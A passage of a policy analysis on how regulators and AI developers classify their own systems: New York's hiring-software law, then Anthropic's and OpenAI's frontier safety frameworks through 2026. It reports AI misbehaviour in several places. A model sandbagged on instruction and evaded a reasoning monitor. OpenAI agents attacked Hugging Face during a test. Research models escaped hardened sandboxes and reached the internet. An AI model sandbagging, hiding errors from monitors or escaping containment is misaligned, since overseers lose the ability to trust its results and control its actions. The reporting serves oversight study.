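Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that such a sample might have revealed. One helps determine how many hours of home care disabled people receive. The other predicts risk among patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for low-income people. Both seem to affect access to health care, one of the areas named in the law, although the Medi-Cal model might fall outside the definition if staff use it only to offer extra help.

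The definition remains unsettled. According to the 2026 inventory, the six named areas do not include others, such as tax, yet the inventory has entries for unemployment insurance and cannabis packaging. In one follow-up question, the department asks whether an output leads to an immediate decision or feeds into a longer review. An agency could conclude that tools used in a longer review are exempt, but the law covers systems that merely assist a decision. The fraud software also stayed on the list, even though the employment department calls it one of many factors.

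### New York City: the same companies, checked twice

New York City's Local Law 144 covers private employers and employment agencies, so it is not strictly a case of government self-assessment. But it depends on the same kind of decision, and its definition closely resembles California's. The law applies to software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion.

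An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before use. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

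The employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to report its conclusion to anyone. Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially" assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources. Suppose an employer bases 40% of a candidate's total on a software score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience. The tool is covered because its score has the largest weight. If the employer changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, the tool is no longer covered, even if most candidates do equally well in the interview and the software score still largely determines who ranks highest.

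In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers did not conclude that the others were breaking the law, because some may not have used hiring software and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. The researchers use "null compliance" to mean that nobody outside the company can tell these cases from a violation.

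The published audits were mostly favourable. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Almost all the published ratios were above 0.8, and a ratio below that is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The hiring tools may be that even-handed, but an employer can also avoid publishing a poor result by dropping the tool or deciding that the law never covered it. Employers and software vendors also choose and pay the auditors, an arrangement that led to falsely low pollution readings in a randomised trial of factory auditors in India.

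The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies across the state, examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. A candidate who gets no notice has little reason to suspect that software was involved, and so little reason to complain. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right place.

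The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

Both teams looked at the same companies, so the gap cannot be due to differences between samples. But the auditors were examining the department's work, so they had reason to look for what it had missed. No court or agency had confirmed the 17 instances. Both teams were also judging whether companies followed the law, which is a broader question than whether each company had correctly decided that its tool was covered.

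Even so, the re-check provides an independent judgement of cases that somebody had already judged, which the inventories in California and the Netherlands do not. New York's first reviewer, the department, was an outside body with legal powers and no stake in the companies' hiring software, and it still seems to have missed most of the problems. If all 17 instances were real violations and included the one the department found, its detection rate was about 6%. At that rate, in the simple model from the first section, where a company that is caught keeps what it has saved, the penalty would have to be 17 times the cost of compliance to deter a company that cared only about money.

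## Anthropic: from fixed safety levels to published risk reports

Unlike most of the organisations described so far, Anthropic writes the rules it uses to classify its own systems. It sets them out in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier safety policy for its Claude models. Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

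Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. Until February 2026 it promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It now publishes regular reports on its models' risks, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The current text, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) listed no later version on 2 December.

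### How Anthropic rates a model

Anthropic starts with threat models, its accounts of how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. For each one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

| Threat | Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons ("CB-1") | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Keep filters on dangerous requests, checks on trusted users and protection against theft of the model |
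| Novel chemical or biological weapons ("CB-2") | The model can stand in for world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise governments on detection |
| Sabotage by AI with goals its developers did not intend | People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe is plausible | Report on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
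| Automated research | The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Log and monitor all critical AI development, research stronger security, test the models' goals |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its specialists test the models and draft the report, colleagues look for gaps in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

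The two officers send their decision, with the report and the colleagues' comments, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision only after it is made, but they must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks.

Anthropic releases new models more often than Risk Reports, so a model's first rating usually appears in its system card, which describes how the company tested it.

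The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which the board must approve after consulting the trust. The people who apply Anthropic's thresholds can therefore propose new ones, whereas a Canadian official who dislikes a score cannot rewrite the questionnaire. Anthropic publishes a log of changes with each version of the policy, so outsiders can see when a threshold has changed.

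### Safety levels, 2023 to 2025

The earlier policy was built around AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. Some rules in the first version were easy to check. Anthropic had to test its models every three months, use 1% of computing power for elicitation, and leave a safety margin large enough that a model would stay below a threshold even if the company scaled it up sixfold.

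In October 2024, as Anthropic (2026) recounts in its log of updates, the company found four lapses:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- It had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin.

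Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The weak elicitation matters most for the tier, because a model that gets one attempt and no room to reason may fail a task it can do. The company said it would track such gaps. After the late tests, it extended the interval to six months, and it replaced the missing margin with informal estimates. These changes made two rules that Anthropic had broken easier to keep, although it had practical reasons for both, since rushed tests tend to be worse and nobody could predict the margin with confidence.

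The same revision replaced preset tests with a rule-out standard, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company measured whether the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, set it virology problems and had experts probe it for dangerous advice. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out the kind of help described in its level 3 threshold. Anthropic therefore released the model with level 3 safeguards, although it had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

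Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard that month, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable for weapons made by amateurs, but the change also made level 3 easier to meet just as Anthropic was about to need it.

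A cautious rating did not guarantee that the safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' conversations with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 Risk Report.

### Claude Opus 4.6: a threshold that was hard to rule out

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

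On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A researcher's job includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a result looks wrong, which are harder to score than a programming task. Once a model does well on the tasks that staff can score, the rating depends largely on their opinion of how well it would do the rest of the job.

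Anthropic applied the higher tier to Opus 4 because it was unsure which tier fit. It kept Opus 4.6 in the lower tier but published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, much like the one the higher tier would have required. Homeland Security took a similar approach with its surveillance towers. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 under level 3 rules for deployment and security, so the lower rating probably spared it little work.

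METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed a related argument in Anthropic's first Risk Report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion after seeing some non-public material, but *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says METR did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Readers without access to that material had less reason than METR to accept the rating.

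### Version 3 and the argument over it

Two weeks after announcing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, including the general promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) to hold back dangerous models until its safeguards were adequate. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For automated research, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans. It recommends that companies that reach this threshold protect their models roughly to the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects, but says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

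Anthropic's main reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the company that stopped may lose the means to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also presented version 3 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the change. He says one original aim was to create "forcing functions". A company that has publicly called a model unsafe without certain safeguards has a strong reason to build those safeguards quickly.

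Version 3 is meant to keep up this pressure through a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to get better at finding ways around its own weapons filters than all the outsiders it pays to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, based on a comparison of its automated attacks with what the outsiders found between April and September. The deadline and defined comparison make this goal easier to check than most of the thresholds, although Anthropic still did the grading.

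Anthropic still promises to delay dangerous models in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead of everyone else with a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The second is when all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy. The company says it remains free to pause anyway and would strongly consider doing so.

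GovAI accepts much of Anthropic's case. Its analysts think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow in practice. They also expect the reports and roadmaps to make Anthropic's work more transparent. But they note that both still rely largely on self-reporting, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

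Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is more critical of how the new system works. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 report, he complains that Anthropic repeatedly concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged. This is a serious weakness because a system that replaces fixed rules with written arguments depends on somebody being willing to reject a poor argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he also points out that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up AI development. The company's business plan therefore depends on the ability that its automated research threshold is supposed to flag as dangerous.

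Version 3 also weakens the incentive to under-classify. Under the old promise, if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to hold it back, possibly for months, while competitors released theirs. In the first section's terms, that made S, the saving from a lower tier, very large. S is now much smaller, so Anthropic has less reason to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. But the public also gets less protection when Anthropic admits that one has.

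### A new threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the old wording focused on models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model reaches the threshold only if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop such a weapon, from designing the agent to releasing it. Anthropic has in mind the expertise of a few hundred specialists worldwide, and weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

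Anthropic called this a clarification, and the new wording does settle some things the old one left open. Nearly any capable model gives an expert team some assistance, and under the old wording a tester could not say how much was enough to count. The new threshold specifies the obstacle the model has to remove and compares its help with what a team could do using the best AI of 2023.

Mowshowitz considers the new threshold narrower, and some hypothetical cases would meet only the old one. For example, a model could help a team that already employs one of those specialists finish in one year what would otherwise take five. The model would have greatly assisted an expert-backed team without replacing any scarce expert.

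In June, within weeks of the rewording, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the new threshold. In the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, the general-use version of the same model, the company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very close to the old threshold. Anthropic might still have placed the model below the old threshold, depending on how much of that help concerned novel weapons, but the decision would have been much harder to defend.

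Anthropic gave Fable 5 extra filters on biological questions. It offers Mythos 5, which has more permissive safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted, so the rating matters most for those organisations.

### The autumn 2026 ratings

Anthropic rated its next models partly by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, placed the model at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same rating. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to place Mythos 5.1 short of CB-2.

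This is a sensible way to save effort, and checking for particular weaknesses is more informative than comparing total scores. The approach also means that an error about Mythos 5.1 would probably carry over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic went further with Claude Sonnet 5.5, supporting its rating by noting that the model was weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence found that the Mythos 5.1 rating depended mostly on sessions in which people worked with the model and judged its advice. The model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and estimating how reliable its own guidance was. People can notice such failings when an automated test might miss them, but the sessions are slow and expensive to repeat. Another team of experts might also get better answers from the model. The newest automated test for CB-2 known to MCNAIR dated from May.

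On automated research, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers and that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model and wrote that it did not intend its work to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Its results are some evidence about the model's abilities, but not an outside rating.

In November, Anthropic also placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agreed in a separate review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

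### A threshold crossed by forecast

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the automated research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". One day later, on 10 November, it told investors in a filing that the company had met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the system card concerned one model, while the filing concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, including the progress it expected from future models.

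The policy allows for this because a model does not have to replace the research staff for the company to reach the threshold. The other route is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automating research. In Anthropic's own example, one year of normal progress combines a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold gain in efficiency:

3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough to double the pace, because twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

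Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define, and it revised the wording in April and again on 8 July. The July version clarifies that the company has not reached the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of runaway acceleration, and AI that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere may just keep progress steady.

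Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July, one week after this change, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. In the example above, that would mean a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI's contribution that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

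Anthropic used a forecast to declare the threshold met, when it could have kept citing this uncertainty to stay in the lower tier. A forecast has the advantage of not waiting for benchmark results, which arrive months after the research behind them. But the decision also placed relatively little burden on the company, which had launched its security research projects by April and met its goal on testing the weapons filters in October. When it told investors that it had met the threshold, it was still "evaluating the implications". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also intends to propose policies on the pace of AI development.

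Outsiders cannot check the forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models.

### When outside review is mandatory

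Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold.
- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that somebody who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

The company decides whether the first condition applies. The second applies if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust considers the redactions significant. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object if they think the public version omits too much.

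The weapons thresholds do not affect this rule. If Anthropic placed a model above CB-2 but below the automated research threshold, it could redact the evidence heavily and still not need an outside reviewer. The same would be true if it wrongly placed a model below CB-2, the error a reviewer would be most useful for catching.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewer. Mowshowitz reports that the trust did not use this power for the August report and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

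The rules for a mandatory review are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic can wait up to a week after sending the report to the board and the trust before sharing it with the reviewers. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, so the review can correct their decision afterwards but cannot delay it.

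Anthropic has also sought reviews that the rule did not require, on varying terms. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic could veto or redact the work, although the company did neither. METR has since agreed to different terms, under which some of its staff work inside Anthropic.

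It is unclear whether the November announcement makes the next review mandatory. Anthropic says that it has met the automated research threshold as a company, but that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed it. The rule applies to reports that cover a model which has crossed the threshold. Under a literal reading, the next Risk Report would need no outside reviewer if it covered only models below the threshold. A summary table in the policy lists outside review among Anthropic's plans for this threshold, with no condition about redactions, but Anthropic tells readers in a footnote not to treat the table as adding any commitments.

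## OpenAI: the High and Critical thresholds

If a model becomes dangerous enough, OpenAI's own rule requires the company to stop developing it until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave up a very similar promise in 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether its next model, Astra, was that dangerous.

The rule is part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety policy. The company published the first version in December 2023 and the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

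### Two thresholds in three categories

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two capability thresholds for each.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
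| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

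A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In biology, these safeguards have to prevent misuse by customers and theft of the model. In cybersecurity, they must also guard against the model acting on its own, contrary to OpenAI's wishes, when staff use it at scale. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only protection against theft. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" in all three categories until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

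The thresholds leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that the High threshold in biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them. It also finds no indication of how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. It is also unclear whether High cybersecurity ability alone triggers the safeguards against a model acting on its own, or whether the model must also be able to work unsupervised for long periods. That question later led to a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

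Companies can also set similar thresholds at very different levels. One sign of Critical self-improvement would be OpenAI producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only that the pace of progress double. The two companies measure progress differently, but if AI tripled a developer's pace, that developer could be above Anthropic's threshold and well below OpenAI's Critical one.

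The 2025 version also stopped rating models on their ability to persuade people. OpenAI now deals with political manipulation through its usage rules instead. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and called for solutions across society. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote an unnamed safety researcher who found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approach it. Without a persuasion category, no model can be placed in a high tier for that risk, whatever tests would have found.

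### Who decides the tier

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the real threshold. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group considers the test scores but is not bound by them. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for more evidence, such as expert testing or laboratory studies.

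For a model above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and how much risk remains. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair, and can decide without the group. The board may reverse a decision. Nobody outside the company has to agree to the tier. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised independent audits of the ratings in the first version but ignored that promise. The second version calls for outside tests only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available.

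The framework's elicitation requirements are fairly demanding. OpenAI is supposed to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available tools. It regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. According to the critique, a lower bound cannot show that a model is below a threshold. That would require a safety margin to allow for what better testing might find, and the framework does not include one.

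### The clause about careless rivals

The most disputed part of the 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

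OpenAI argues that its safeguards prevent less harm once someone else has released a dangerous model. If anyone can get help with a weapon from an unprotected model, filters on ChatGPT will mostly inconvenience honest users. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, told Fortune that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed.

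The conditions limit such a race, because OpenAI has to keep stronger safeguards than the rival it is responding to. But they also tie its minimum to the least careful developer. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 20%. The last condition would allow OpenAI to lower its rate to 21%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent a large reduction, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

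The critique nevertheless supports the clause, because a public adjustment is better than a quiet one and the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. Its author does not trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival, though. The framework also offers a less visible route, since the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and this part of the text does not require a public acknowledgement. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it announced Astra's release, and based its case on its own safeguards.

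### ChatGPT agent and the precautionary High rating

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and applied its High safeguards for the first time, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI had been preparing for that threshold since at least June, so the safeguards were probably less burdensome than they would have been a year earlier. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December the company was planning as though any new model could reach High.

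The framework does not contain a rule-out standard, so OpenAI was more cautious with ChatGPT agent than its text required. It still uses the same approach in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the scores that led the company to treat Astra as High:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
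| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, the third only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. A model that refuses a question may well know the answer, so a company that ignored refusals could get a lower rating by training its model to refuse more questions. OpenAI adds that two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful, and that laboratory studies could still show that the High rating is wrong.

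### Astra: from doubt to release in four weeks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High.

OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted the files that make up the model, and set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt dangerous actions. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

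*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20%. The company slowed down partly because of the threshold, but the two-week pause also followed a break-in in July, when other OpenAI agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test.

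The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

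### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from sessions in which its experts gave Astra a goal, standard research tools and the source code of a widely used program. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found new flaws in a well-protected operating system and used one to take control within 12 hours.

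The automated tests were less conclusive. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 browser flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were already public, and in one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws, and during that test Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported. On another internal test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

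Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's attacks included zero-day exploits against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI could have used this last result to argue for the lower tier. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's own experts had demonstrated complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI gave itself the higher rating anyway, which is good evidence that it did not game this decision. The UK AI Security Institute later found that its own test supported the rating.

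### Was the Critical tier as costly as it looked?

Astra was on sale 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, although the framework's instruction to halt development suggests that a Critical rating could stop a model for months. The new security requirements delayed research and used a lot of computing power, but OpenAI never announced a complete halt and continued smaller-scale work on Astra throughout.

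This may have been consistent with the framework, since on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that the model met the threshold. When it later declared the model Critical, it announced in the same post that it considered its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI therefore never publicly rated a model Critical while lacking safeguards it considered sufficient. The order of events may reflect how long the tests took, but a company that controls both the tests and the announcement can always arrange for this order.

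OpenAI followed another part of the framework less closely. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising to "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it rated Astra under the old version. It described Astra's safeguards in detail but published no general standard that outsiders could use to judge whether those safeguards were enough for a Critical model.

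The break-in had also changed OpenAI's incentives. In the first section's terms, F, the loss from being caught with too low a tier, was unusually high just after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, an attack over which California later sued. S, the saving from a lower tier, was smaller than usual, because OpenAI needed much of the new security whichever tier it gave Astra. The Critical label may also have helped sales to companies that wanted a model to find flaws in their own software. OpenAI's decision shows that a developer will sometimes choose the highest tier for its own model, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if that tier meant withholding a product for a year.

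### Astra's lower ratings

OpenAI found that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement. Just before the biology finding, it retired two of its three tests for the Critical threshold and added three new ones, with preliminary pass marks based on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests now in use. On one, predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the best version scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. The change of tests does not seem to have lowered the rating, because Astra did far worse on the retired tests, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% on one and 11% against a threshold of 90% on the other.

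For self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78%), which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. That is already a lot of useful work for a mid-career engineer's assistant. The test also does not measure how much faster OpenAI's researchers work with Astra, which is closer to what the threshold describes. But a High rating would have required only security controls that Astra already needed because of its other ratings, so OpenAI had little reason to avoid one.

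A harder problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it hid anything in the biology tests, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it was for earlier models. The Critical rating in cybersecurity does not have this weakness, because a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser.

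### Changes after Astra's release

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet despite the company's new security. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star", and said AI was still too unpredictable for safety cases to be as rigorous as in those industries.

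In October OpenAI moved this training to offline environments and had its strongest models attack them. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

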